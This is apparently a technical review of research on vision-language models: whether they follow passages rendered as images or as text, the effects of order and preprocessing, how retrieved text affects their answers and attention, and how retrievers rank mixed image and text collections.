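The external-source following rate (EFR) is the share of questions on which the model gives the passage's answer in all three of three attempts. Requiring three matches makes it unlikely that a model scores by chance. The image-over-text gap, G, compares the rates for the two formats:

G = 100 × [EFR(image) − EFR(text)] / [EFR(image) + EFR(text)].

G runs from −100 to 100, and a positive value means that the model follows images more often than text. If a model follows rendered passages on 60% of questions and text passages on 40%, G is 100 × 20/100 = 20.

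Rates of 6% and 4% also give a G of 20, although they differ by only 2 percentage points, because the normalization magnifies small differences when both rates are low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a G of 19.38 in one of the two-passage tests on NQ-SWAP, but its two rates differ by only 4.28 points. Dividing 4.28 by 0.1938 gives the sum of the two rates, 22.1%, so the model followed the image about 13% of the time and the text about 9%.

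Normalization can also reverse the ranking of two models. With a single ConflictQA passage, GPT-4o has a slightly larger difference in points than GPT-5.4 (11.63 against 10.84) but a smaller G (9.75 against 15.29), because GPT-4o follows passages more often in both formats.

The table gives G for every model. Where two figures stand together, the first is for ConflictQA and the second for NQ-SWAP.

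| Model | One passage | Two passages, image first | Two passages, text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.86 / 22.63 | 79.41 / 4.26 | 84.62 / 19.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.29 / 3.80 | 1.80 / 4.38 | 63.37 / 6.92 |
| GPT-4o | 9.75 / −14.74 | 4.40 / 6.89 | −19.05 / 4.80 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.64 / 12.98 | −38.24 / −55.51 | 79.25 / 10.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.54 / 6.74 | −42.64 / −5.64 | 43.77 / 33.50 |
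| MiniCPM-o2.6 | 1.09 / 1.86 | 5.42 / −26.18 | 26.36 / −42.27 |
| OmniVinci | −1.81 / −2.87 | −64.66 / 0.94 | 86.58 / −0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.32 / 5.49 | −19.37 / −11.87 | 65.61 / 16.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.09 / 3.80 | −68.98 / 33.10 | 73.82 / 29.51 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.46 / 8.53 | −21.32 / −40.04 | 84.87 / 42.92 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.27 / 3.44 | −93.03 / −47.25 | 58.77 / 21.58 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −5.34 / −9.75 | −81.64 / −31.38 | −85.65 / −43.28 |
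| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −9.17 / −34.17 | −95.45 / −78.76 | −94.86 / −75.67 |

### One passage at a time

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the strongest preference for images. On ConflictQA, it followed about 53% of passages given as images and 21% of the same passages given as text. For GPT-5.4, the rates were about 41% and 30%. The two LLaVA models preferred text on both datasets. On NQ-SWAP, the smaller one followed about 57% of passages given as text and 28% of those given as images.

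Nine of the 13 models have a positive G on each dataset, and the researchers describe the preference for images as weak but pervasive. On ConflictQA, however, the eight open models outside the LLaVA family all have a G within about four of zero. For InternVL3-38B, the difference is six questions out of 740. The evidence for an image preference comes mainly from Claude and, less firmly, from GPT-5.4, while GPT-4o's preference changes direction between datasets. The results are better evidence against a general preference for text, since most models showed none when the wording was identical.

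Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 VLMs the same exam questions and mathematical problems as text and as images. Almost all of the models did better with text, even on questions they could transcribe perfectly. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 84.4% with text and 77.0% with images on the general-knowledge exam MMLU. This result is compatible with the finding from the knowledge-conflict test, because a model may reason less well about a question in an image and still accept a claim in one more readily. Many of the passages in that test are false, so a model that follows them more often makes more mistakes.

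Illegible type is an unlikely cause of the differences. Lee and colleagues had three of the open models transcribe the rendered passages and compared the transcripts with the originals using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. All three scored above 98 out of 100, so they can read the images when asked to, though they may read less closely when answering a question.

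### Two passages that disagree

In the second test, each model received two passages, one as text and one as an image of text. The passages contradicted each other and the model's belief. The researchers presented each passage in both formats, so that a more persuasive passage could not favour one format. They then repeated the test with the text and image in the opposite order.

On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever source came last. When the text came last, it followed the text about 73% of the time and the image 13%. When the image came last, it followed the image about 74% of the time and the text 11%. Its score moved from −68.98 with the image first to +73.82 with the text first. Only 135 pairs of passages passed the filter for this model, but the change in score is too large to be due to chance.

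Reversing the order of the text and image changed the sign of G in eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA. Seven of these favoured whichever source came last, and GPT-4o favoured whichever came first. Among the other five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniCPM-o2.6 favoured the image in both orders, and the two LLaVA models favoured the text.

On NQ-SWAP, the researchers count six models whose G changed sign when the order changed. Of the seven that kept their sign, the three proprietary models and Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured images, while MiniCPM-o2.6 and the two LLaVA models favoured text. The count may be one too low, because two tables give opposite signs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image first. The main table gives a G of +33.10, but the table of unnormalized differences gives −20.18 points. The negative sign looks more likely, because the model switched sources in 29% of individual cases when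 the order changed, about as often as similar models whose G did change sign.

Counting sign changes is a crude way to measure sensitivity to order. It misses GPT-5.4's move from 1.80 to 63.37 on ConflictQA but includes OmniVinci's move from 0.94 to −0.77 on NQ-SWAP. The share of cases in which a model switched sources is more informative. On ConflictQA, this share was 67% for OmniVinci, 60% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4% for Claude and zero for the smaller LLaVA model.

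Lee and colleagues conclude that modality preference is better understood as an artefact of the test than as a fixed property of a model. This conclusion fits the Qwen and InternVL models well but is too strong for four of the 13 models. In all six columns of results, Claude and GPT-5.4 lean towards images and both LLaVA models lean towards text. Deng and colleagues found a similar contrast with photographs. An earlier Claude Sonnet seldom followed false text, while the LLaVA-NeXT models usually did.

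The gaps were generally larger on ConflictQA. The researchers suggest that format matters more when the two passages differ more in content. In NQ-SWAP, 98% of the original and altered passages are identical apart from the answer, so a model receives nearly the same passage twice. The datasets also differ in who wrote the passages and in what the questions ask, so testing this explanation would require varying only the overlap between passages.

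### Separating modality from position

A test with one fixed order can't separate modality bias from position bias. If the image always comes first, a model biased towards text and a model biased towards the last source will both answer from the text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B would appear strongly biased towards text if the image always came first, and towards images if the image always came last.

Testing both orders makes a rough separation possible. Let M be the model's lean towards images and P its lean towards the last source. If the two simply add, G is M − P with the image first and M + P with the image last, so M is the average of the two results and P is half their difference. On ConflictQA this gives:

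| Model | Lean towards images (M) | Lean towards the last source (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.6 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4 | 71.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | −17.1 | 75.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | −95.2 | 0.3 |

These values are approximate because G only ranges from −100 to 100, and effects near those limits no longer add. The log-odds of one answer against the other have no limits, so they are a better scale for a crossed test, in which format and position vary independently.

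Call the two passages A and B, and measure the log-odds of A's answer against B's. Let a be the advantage A has because its content is more convincing, m the advantage of being the image, and p the advantage of coming last. The four mixed arrangements should then give:

| First source | Last source | Expected log-odds of A's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as image | B as text | a + m − p | −0.7 |
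| B as text | A as image | a + m + p | 1.3 |
| A as text | B as image | a − m − p | −0.9 |
| B as image | A as text | a − m + p | 1.1 |

Adding the first two rows, subtracting the last two and dividing by four gives m, which in the example is (−0.7 + 1.3 + 0.9 − 1.1)/4 = 0.1. Adding the two rows with A last, subtracting the two with A first and dividing by four gives p = 1.0. This imaginary model has almost no modality bias and a strong position bias.

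Four more arrangements, with both passages as text or both as images, would show whether order matters as much when the formats match. Lee and colleagues ran such arrangements and report G values between about −20 and +6, far smaller than many of the gaps with mixed formats. But they define G as a comparison between an image and a text, so it is unclear what it means for two texts. If it compares the first source with the last, the strong bias toward the last source appears only when the formats differ, and the effects of order and modality interact rather than add.

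The rest of the prompt also has to stay the same. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction first and the question last, and swapped only the order of the two sources in between, here a photograph and a false description. They tested every question with the answer letters assigned both ways. In three VLMs, moving the photograph from before the text to after it raised the share of answers that followed the photograph by 12 to 28 points. With unrelated text, the same move changed that share by less than three points, so the effect depends on the conflict between the sources.

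Li and colleagues also showed that the position of the instructions can reverse the effect of putting the image last. Deng and colleagues had found that Phi3.5 followed the text more when the image came last, but in their prompt the instructions and a warning about the text moved along with the text. When Li and colleagues repeated this arrangement with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, moving the image last lowered the share of image answers by 28.6 points. When they kept the same instructions and warning at the front, moving the image last raised the share by 9.5 points.

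The position of the question also matters. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) moved a picture through multiple-choice prompts in which nothing contradicted it. When the picture came after the question and the options, seven VLMs changed 41.0% of their answers and their average accuracy fell by 18.6 points. When it came after the instruction but before the question, only 4.2% of answers changed and accuracy stayed the same. *Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* also treats placing images last as a disadvantage. These findings are consistent with the results on conflicts, where the last source still came before the question. The causal mask is a plausible reason for the drop in accuracy.

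A preference for the last of two sources also doesn't carry over to longer lists. Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly followed the last source on ConflictQA, but in the KB-VQA tests it did best when the gold passage came first among ten. The two sets of tests differ in task and format as well as list length, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains the change.

### A rendered gold passage among text distractors

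Lee and colleagues tested whether format matters in retrieval by giving models the gold passage for each of 170 MS MARCO questions, either as text or as an image. The passage appeared alone, or in the first, middle or last position among nine distractors, which were always text. ROUGE-L measured how closely each answer matched the reference answer.

Rendering the gold passage as an image helped most clearly when the passage was in the middle, where models often neglect text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score there rose by 6.59 points. The researchers suggest that developers could render important passages as images to draw a model's attention to them.

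The sample is small for an effect of this size. If the improvement varied between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, its standard error would be 2.3 points. The researchers also singled out the Gemini figure from several models and positions, which makes it more likely to overstate the typical gain.

The gold passage was also the only image in the list, so rendering it as an image may have helped by making it stand out. *VTCBench (2025)* offers some support for this explanation, since it found a U-shaped curve even when the whole text was in image form. On questions that required inference, with a text of about 16,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered more than 40% correctly when the relevant fact was at either end but as few as 3.4% when it was in the middle. However, these tests used a different model and much longer texts.

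A direct check would be to render a distractor as an image instead of the gold passage. If the model then copied wrong answers from the distractor more often, the image format would be attracting attention regardless of what the passage contained. This matters in practice because a retrieval system doesn't know which passage is gold. It could render the top-ranked passage, but that might make the model's errors worse whenever the retriever ranked a distractor first.

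### Changing how the model receives the image

VLMs differ in how they resize and divide an image before turning it into tokens. To test whether this affects modality preference, Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B images preprocessed as in LLaVA-v1.6. They fitted each rendered passage to a grid, cut it into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and added a small version of the whole image. They left the model's weights and the written prompt unchanged.

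With a single NQ-SWAP passage, the model's G fell from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA-v1.6-7B's −34.92. In the reverse test, resizing images by Qwen's rule before giving them to LLaVA raised its G only to −30.91. Image preparation can therefore produce a preference for text in one model, but correcting it only slightly reduced LLaVA's preference.

The two models may prefer text for different reasons, even though their results (−37 and −35) are similar. Qwen2.5-VL was not trained on images tiled in this way and may have found the words harder to read. The transcription check used passages in their normal form, so it can't rule this out. Asking Qwen2.5-VL to transcribe the tiled images would show how much of the change comes from reading errors.

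### Why rendered passages may not stand for pictures

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the things they name, to measure how much accuracy VLMs lose when they have to recognize a picture instead of reading a word. Accuracy fell in all 42 VLMs tested, by an average of 19.6 points. The loss was much smaller when the replacements were images of the written words.

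How strongly models follow an image also depends on whether it is a photograph or an image of text. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models an image, a recording and a text that named three different things. The image was either a photograph, of a cat for example, or a written statement that a cat was involved. When the recording was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image alone in 49.7% of cases with a photograph and 12.7% with a written statement.

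Order also affects this comparison. Given the same kind of recording, Gemma 4 E4B followed written statements more often than photographs when the image came first (76% against 55%), and photographs more often than statements when the image came last (66% against 46%). A crossed test on rendered passages therefore can't predict even the direction of the order effect for photographs in this model.

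Rendered passages don't fully represent real documents either. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found that changing only the font could change accuracy by up to 38 points, with handwriting lowering it the most. On questions about scientific articles, all five models they tested did better with images of the original pages than with the extracted text. On questions about Wikipedia pages, five of six did worse with screenshots. Lee and colleagues found that colouring a whole passage had little effect on which source a model followed, but highlighting only the answer had a much larger effect. Real pages contain headings, bold type and coloured boxes, any of which could draw a model to a particular answer.

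Lee and colleagues did not test photographs, figures or charts. The closest text equivalent of a chart would be a table of the same values, but the comparison would be less exact than for a rendered passage, because reading a value from the height of a bar is harder than reading it from a table.

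## Comparing answers and attention with and without retrieved text

Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, and Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, both blame recorruption, in which accurate retrieved text turns a right answer wrong, on a loss of attention to the image. An, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had concluded nearly the opposite, that VLMs attend too much to the image and too little to the text. The two sides disagree largely because they are explaining different errors.

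### Corrected and spoiled answers

The basic experiment asks each question twice, once without text and once with it. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right when the text is added. The degradation rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, so it measures recorruption. If A is the accuracy without text, the accuracy with text is

A × (1 − degradation rate) + (1 − A) × correction rate.

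In one test, Jung and Wang asked SkySenseGPT-7B, a VLM for satellite images, what kind of place each picture showed. The pictures came from NWPU-RESISC45, a collection covering 45 types of scene. Without text, the model got 68.90% right. Adding text corrected 44.68% of its wrong answers and spoiled 24.75% of its right ones, which gives

0.6890 × 0.7525 + 0.3110 × 0.4468 = 0.657, or 65.7%.

Out of 1,000 pictures, the model would get 689 right without text. With text, it would lose 171 of those and gain 139 others, leaving 657. The text was nearly twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to turn a right one wrong, but accuracy still fell because the model had more right answers than wrong ones to begin with. Comparing accuracy alone would show a drop of about 3 points, but not that 310 answers had changed between right and wrong.

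Jung and Wang ran the comparison on six models and three tasks:

| Model | Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Correction rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Chest X-rays | 63.76% | 66.33% | 28.00% | 13.56% |
| CheXagent-8B | Chest X-rays | 65.51% | 64.56% | 15.88% | 10.36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Pronouns | 84.91% | 84.34% | 26.62% | 5.41% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | Pronouns | 90.24% | 90.89% | 31.05% | 2.64% |
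| SkySenseGPT-7B | Satellite images | 68.90% | 65.74% | 44.68% | 24.75% |
| EarthDial | Satellite images | 93.13% | 91.28% | 60.82% | 6.47% |

(The paper's main table labels the Qwen model as the 7-billion-parameter version, but its fuller tables give the same figures for the 3-billion version.)

Jung and Wang also divide the correction rate by the degradation rate, but this ratio is hard to interpret without the starting accuracy, A. Text raises accuracy only if the ratio is above A/(1 − A). EarthDial's ratio is 9.4, about five times SkySenseGPT's, yet its accuracy fell too. EarthDial started at 93% accuracy, so its ratio needed to exceed 13.6.

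The rates for X-rays have a different meaning because the models wrote short reports, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1 by how well the findings matched those in the true report. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as a loss of 0.2. MedGemma's degradation rate of 13.56% is therefore an average loss of points among reports that were at least partly right, and the formula above doesn't apply.

Some recorruption is also due to chance, because a model's right answers include lucky ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. A second attempt would appear to spoil 10% of its right answers and correct 90% of its wrong ones, even with no text added. Zhao and colleagues avoided this randomness by having their models always choose the most probable token, but any added text can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Adding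 irrelevant text of the same length would show how many answers change for this reason.

### How accurate the text was

Only one of Jung and Wang's three tasks used accurate text without distractors. It paired photographs from FACET, a set of images of people labelled by profession and gender, with a gender-neutral Wikipedia introduction to the person's profession. The model wrote a short story about the person, and it counted as correct if its pronouns matched the labelled gender. The degradation rates on this task were 5.4% and 2.6%.

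For the X-rays, the models received several retrieved reports, with the patient's own report in the middle and other patients' reports around it. For the satellite images, they received one paragraph about the right type of scene and four about other types that the retriever had rated as similar. The 24.75% degradation rate therefore doesn't measure the harm done by accurate text alone, because four of the five paragraphs suggested a wrong answer to SkySenseGPT, much as the Munich passage did in the Dresden example.

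The instructions also differed. For X-rays and pronouns, the models were told to refer to the text when describing the image, so a model that copied from the text was partly following instructions. For satellite images, the models were told to treat the image as the main evidence, and SkySenseGPT still had the highest degradation rate in the table.

Zhao and colleagues used passages that an existing benchmark marks as relevant to questions from OK-VQA, E-VQA and InfoSeek. For E-VQA, these are the passages from which the questions were written. For InfoSeek, people had checked that the passages described the pictured subject. For OK-VQA, a passage only had to contain the words of the answer. For example, one question asks what it is called when a player misses the ball in the pictured game. The answer is "strike", so a passage about a labour dispute could be marked as relevant.

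| Model | Condition | OK-VQA | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Without text | 61.65% | 17.57% | 8.01% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | With text | 65.46% | 53.89% | 44.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Without text | 61.92% | 25.15% | 19.58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With text | 63.80% | 82.21% | 45.71% |

Recorruption can reduce accuracy most on OK-VQA, where the models already answered most questions correctly without retrieved text. Retrieved text raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by only 1.9 points on OK-VQA, compared with 57 points on E-VQA.

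### Visual attention mass and sharpness

To look for a cause, Jung and Wang measured the attention paid by the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Let A(i) be the weight that this token gives to token i, and let V be the set of image tokens. The visual attention mass is

M = Σ A(i), where the sum runs over all i in V.

Dividing each image token's weight by this total gives its share of the visual attention, a(i) = A(i)/M. The visual attention sharpness is

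S = 1 − [−Σ a(i) log a(i)] / log |V|,

where |V| is the number of image tokens. This is the sparsity score from *Who is in the Spotlight*, which runs from 0 for evenly spread attention to 1 for attention on a single patch.

Suppose an image has four patches. Without retrieved text, two patches receive an attention weight of 0.2 each and the other two receive none, so M is 0.4 and S is 0.5. With retrieved text, each patch receives 0.05, so M falls to 0.2 and S to 0. The model now gives the image half as much attention and spreads it evenly across the patches.

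Both measures fell in MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B when Jung and Wang added text. They call the result visual blindness.

Zhao and colleagues measured the image's share of attention in the last layer, averaged over attention heads, while the model generated its answer. On OK-VQA, adding retrieved text lowered this share by 12.1% to 41.1%, depending on the model. The attention that remained on the image also shifted from the object the question asked about towards the background.

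The evidence for this second effect is a set of example pictures. The researchers had to remove the attention sinks among the image tokens to make the effect visible. The sinks were the same with and without text, and they were the most-attended areas in the maps before they were removed. Jung and Wang's sharpness measure includes every image token, so it can't distinguish attention focused on a relevant object from attention focused on a sink.

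The extra attention to the text doesn't necessarily go to the answer either. Zhao and colleagues looked at the three text tokens that received the most attention in each case, and most were function words, digits or irrelevant terms.

### How much of the fall is mechanical

Adding text lowers the visual attention mass even if the image tokens' scores stay the same, because each token's attention weight is its positive score divided by the sum of all tokens' scores. Suppose the image tokens' scores add up to 3 and the question's to 1, so the image gets 3/4 of the attention. If the added text contributes 2, the image's share drops to 3/6. Jung and Wang acknowledge that longer prompts inevitably have this effect.

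Pure dilution could be tested in two ways. Every earlier token should lose the same proportion of its attention, so a 41% loss for the image should come with a 41% loss for the question. Within each attention head, attention over the image should also stay equally sharp, because the image tokens keep their shares relative to one another.

The fall in sharpness is therefore more informative than the fall in mass. The image comes before the retrieved text, so the causal mask prevents the text from changing the image tokens. Sharpness must fall either because the last token now carries information from the text or because that token is farther from the image, since position encodings make attention scores depend on distance. Replacing the retrieved text with filler of the same length would separate these two causes.

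The way VLMs represent text and images may also lead them to attend more to text. *Unveiling Intrinsic Text Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) attributes part of VLMs' text bias to a mismatch between image and text tokens in the vectors that the model compares to compute attention.

### The end of a document and the end of a list

Jung and Wang also argue that the models copy from the end of the text. They used ROUGE-L to measure how much the models' X-ray reports overlapped with successive parts of the retrieved document. The overlap was fairly even across the document when the models had not seen it, but was concentrated at the end when they had.

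In a second test, Jung and Wang divided the text into five segments and selected cases where only one contained the evidence for the right answer. MedGemma-4B and CheXagent-8B were most accurate when that was the last segment. They conclude that many right answers are coincidences, because the model copies the end of the text and the answer happens to be there.

A simpler explanation for the overlap is that radiology reports usually end with the doctor's conclusions, under the heading "Impression", and the researchers asked the models for the "primary impressions" of each X-ray. A model that read the whole report and answered properly would also overlap most with its end. This explanation works only if "document" means a single report. If it means the whole list of reports, the end belongs to other patients, and copying from it would be a mistake. The paper uses "document" and "context" interchangeably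 in this analysis, so it is hard to tell which meaning applies.

In the accuracy test, the researchers did not move the same evidence to different positions in the text, so each segment has its own set of cases, and some sets may be harder than others. Jung and Wang interpret the wider error bars for the earlier segments as a sign of unstable performance, but having fewer cases would also widen them.

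Position within a passage also differs from position in a list of passages. Liu, Gu and colleagues moved whole passages and found that readers did best when the gold passage came first. A reader could favour the first passage in a list but the last sentences within each passage. An experimenter could test both by putting the answer at the start or end of a passage and that passage first or last in the list, which makes four arrangements.

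Jung and Wang provide some evidence about the role of position in the list. On the X-ray task, attention in the final layer leaned towards the last report. This doesn't directly conflict with the KB-VQA results, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and Jung and Wang measured attention here while the KB-VQA study measured accuracy.

### The opposite diagnosis

An and colleagues address a different failure, in which a VLM has the right text but doesn't use it. They attribute this to attention that is biased towards some tokens over others, and to conflicts between the text and what the model learned in training. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attention bias is that image tokens receive more attention in early layers than the text tokens related to the answer. An and colleagues' method, ALFAR, shifts attention from the image to the relevant text.

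A follow-up study, *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation* (An, Nie and colleagues, 2026), tested LLaVA-1.5 on a multiple-choice version of InfoSeek. The model scored 39.2% without retrieved text and 65.5% with the correct passage, so it still got about a third of the questions wrong when the answer was in its prompt. By the study's measure, the model relied on its memory 46.9% of the time and on the passage 53.1%.

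Zhao and colleagues' results also contain many failures of this kind. On the original InfoSeek, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 56.0% of the questions wrong with relevant text. It answered 8.0% correctly without text, so recorruption can account for at most 8 of those 56 points. The remaining errors, at least 86% of the total, were on questions that the model got wrong both with and without text. On E-VQA, that share is at least 62%. In the satellite test, recorruption accounts for about half of SkySenseGPT's errors with text (171 of 343 per 1,000 pictures).

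A model's degradation rate may be high because it pays less attention to the image, and its correction rate may be low because it neglects the text. A model can have both problems. MedGemma's average score on X-rays rose by less than 3 points when the reports it received included the patient's own, so it gained little from a text that described the correct findings.

The studies also differ in what they measured and where:

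| | Jung and Wang | Zhao and colleagues | An and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | X-rays, satellite images, pronouns | OK-VQA, E-VQA, InfoSeek | InfoSeek and other knowledge questions |
| Added text | Accurate text, with distractors in two of three tasks | Passages marked as relevant | Top search result, correct for 58.4% of multiple-choice InfoSeek questions |
| Attention measure | Total for all image tokens | Total for all image tokens | Average per image or text token |
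| Attention from | Last token of the prompt | Tokens of the answer, in the last layer | Last token of the prompt, in each attention head |

Comparing total attention instead of average attention per token can reverse the conclusion about which modality the model favours. Suppose 500 image tokens receive 50% of the attention, or 0.1% each. Researchers then add 800 text tokens, which receive 40% and reduce all other shares proportionally. The image's total falls from 50% to 30%, which is less than the text's total, but each image token still receives more attention than each text token (0.06% compared with 0.05%).

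Averages also depend on image resolution. *Diagnosing the Curse*, by He, Liao and colleagues, points out that a higher resolution divides the attention given to the image among more tokens, which can make a model appear heavily biased towards text when its behaviour hasn't changed.

The layer matters at least as much. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* reports that in LLaVA-1.5, the share of attention that text tokens give to the image drops from 68% in the first layer to 7% by layer 4 and about 4% after layer 18. A study that measured only the last layer would therefore miss the strong early focus on the image. A 41% fall from a 4% share is also less than two percentage points of total attention. By the late layers, earlier ones may already have passed the useful visual information to other tokens.

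The two sides also disagree about what attention to the image means. An and colleagues classify attention heads that focus on image tokens as "parametric", meaning they draw on remembered knowledge. Jung and Wang treat the same attention as a sign that the model is using visual evidence. Jung and Wang's interpretation suits X-rays and satellite images, where the answer is visible. In KB-VQA, however, the picture usually identifies the subject, and the answer comes from memory or from the retrieved text. When retrieved text makes a correct KB-VQA answer wrong, it may have overridden the model's memory rather than what the picture showed.

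Zhao and colleagues compared ALFAR with ordinary retrieval on four models and three benchmarks, using passages marked as relevant. ALFAR raised accuracy in five of the twelve combinations, lowered it in six and left one unchanged. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 2.4. If too little attention to the text were the main problem, shifting attention towards relevant text should have helped more consistently. However, Zhao and colleagues developed a rival method, and An and colleagues report large gains in their own tests of ALFAR.

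### Whether lost attention explains the errors

Jung and Wang's own results are the strongest evidence against a simple causal account. They compared visual attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B between cases where the text led to a right answer and cases of recorruption, and found that its mass and sharpness were statistically indistinguishable. A fall in attention that is the same in both groups can't explain which answers go wrong.

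Jung and Wang interpret this as an "illusion of success", in which the model answers correctly without using the image. Zhao and colleagues found some cases that fit this description. The model still gave the right answer with the image removed, and its attention went mainly to the words that supported that answer. But relying on the text can be reasonable, for example when a model has identified Dresden's main station and a passage names the station's operator.

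A weaker version of the claim is still possible. Added text may reduce the influence of the image on every question, so that the answer depends more on whether the text is right. The content of the text would then decide which answers go wrong. Zhao and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B on InfoSeek, with different numbers and sources of passages, fit this version better:

| Passages in the prompt | Marked as relevant | Found by a CLIP retriever |
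|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.31% | 24.21% |
| 3 | 44.01% | 15.68% |
| 5 | 40.46% | 9.86% |

Going from one passage to five lowered accuracy by 3 points with relevant passages and by 14 points with passages from the retriever. If the passages were of similar length, dilution should have been similar in both cases, so most of the extra loss seems to come from the content of the additional passages. In their conference slides, Zhao and colleagues describe recorruption as a problem of inference, not retrieval quality. That may be true when the text is correct, but retrieval quality clearly had a large effect on overall accuracy.

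Raising visual attention while keeping the retrieved text is a more direct test. Jung and Wang's remedy, BAIR, moves visual attention back towards the level it has without retrieved text. It lowered SkySenseGPT's degradation rate only from 24.75% to 23.63%, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for each figure. For MedGemma on X-rays, the rate fell further, from 13.56% to 8.40%. BAIR also weakens attention to the start or end of the text, so neither drop can be attributed to increased visual attention alone.

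Jung and Wang also recorded attention only at the point before the first token of the answer. An X-ray report runs to many tokens, and the model may attend to the image again later. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) tracks attention to the image, the text, the instruction and the earlier output at every step, in tasks that require a model to switch between picture and text. Applying this method to recorrupted answers could show whether attention to the image drops where the answer goes wrong.

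*CC-VQA* (2026) attributes errors after retrieval to conflicts between the retrieved text and the model's memory, an explanation that does not rely on the amount of visual attention. These conflicts often arise because a similarity search has returned text about the wrong thing.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) describes the opposite outcome of such a conflict, in which memory overrides the prompt. When the prompt named its subject in words, VLMs used attention to detect the conflict and suppressed the early feed-forward layers, which normally retrieve stored facts. When the subject appeared as an image, the models recognized it later, the suppression failed, and they gave the remembered answer. Asking them to reason step by step made little difference, but including more image information in the prompt reduced the problem. These results support An and colleagues' view that VLMs underuse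 what they are given, but suggest that the cause is late recognition of the image rather than too much attention to it.

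## Which kinds of item systems retrieve and cite

In most tests so far, the experimenters chose which items the reader model received. In a working system, the retriever selects them, and many retrievers rank irrelevant text above relevant images when a collection contains both. The reader model may then receive the best image late in its input or not at all. Its citations are easy to count but hard to interpret, because the same fact often appears in both a passage and a figure of a document, and because a model can cite an item it didn't use.

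### Searching a mixed collection

*Chaos in the Text* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used charts from ChartQA and slides from SlideVQA. A VLM wrote a detailed description and a short summary of each image, so every document could appear as text (the description), as the original image, or as a combined item (the image with the summary). The researchers built many collections from the same documents, randomly assigning each document one of the three forms in preset proportions. All the questions were text.

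They scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top. If a question has one relevant document, the score is 100 when that document ranks first, 50 when it ranks third, 33 when it ranks seventh and zero when it falls outside the top ten.

Retrieval scores followed a V-shaped curve, high when the collection was all images or all text and much lower when it contained both. Items that combined an image with text reduced the drop. In the three retrievers examined most closely, Jina-CLIP-v2 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, the relevant document received the highest similarity score as text, a lower one as a combined item and the lowest as an image. For most questions, a similar but irrelevant text scored higher than the relevant image.

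A fixed bonus for text is enough to produce the V. Suppose a retriever gives the right image a similarity of 0.30 and a wrong image 0.20, and adds 0.25 to any text. When both documents are images, the right one ranks first. If only the wrong one is converted to text, it scores 0.45 and ranks first instead. If both are converted, the right one scores 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45, so the right one ranks first again. A benchmark whose documents all have the same form therefore can't detect this bias.

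| Retriever | Images only | Mixed collection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-L | 40.9 | 3.8 | 37.0 |
| CLIP-ViT-L | 48.1 | 9.2 | 38.9 |
| AltCLIP | 49.5 | 19.7 | 29.9 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 | 51.4 | 42.7 | 8.7 |
| UniME-Phi3.5-V | 67.3 | 57.4 | 10.0 |
| VisRAG-Ret | 75.7 | 46.4 | 29.4 |
| Jina-embeddings-v5-omni | 77.4 | 61.9 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 | 36.3 |

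Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B had the highest NDCG@10 on images alone, averaged over six sets of questions about documents. On the mixed collection, it fell behind two retrievers that it had beaten on images. Bias can't account for the whole loss, because the mixed collection also merges all six datasets and so contains more distractors. A cleaner test kept the image collection and added either irrelevant images or the same number of irrelevant texts from Wikipedia. The added images lowered the scores modestly, while the texts lowered them sharply.

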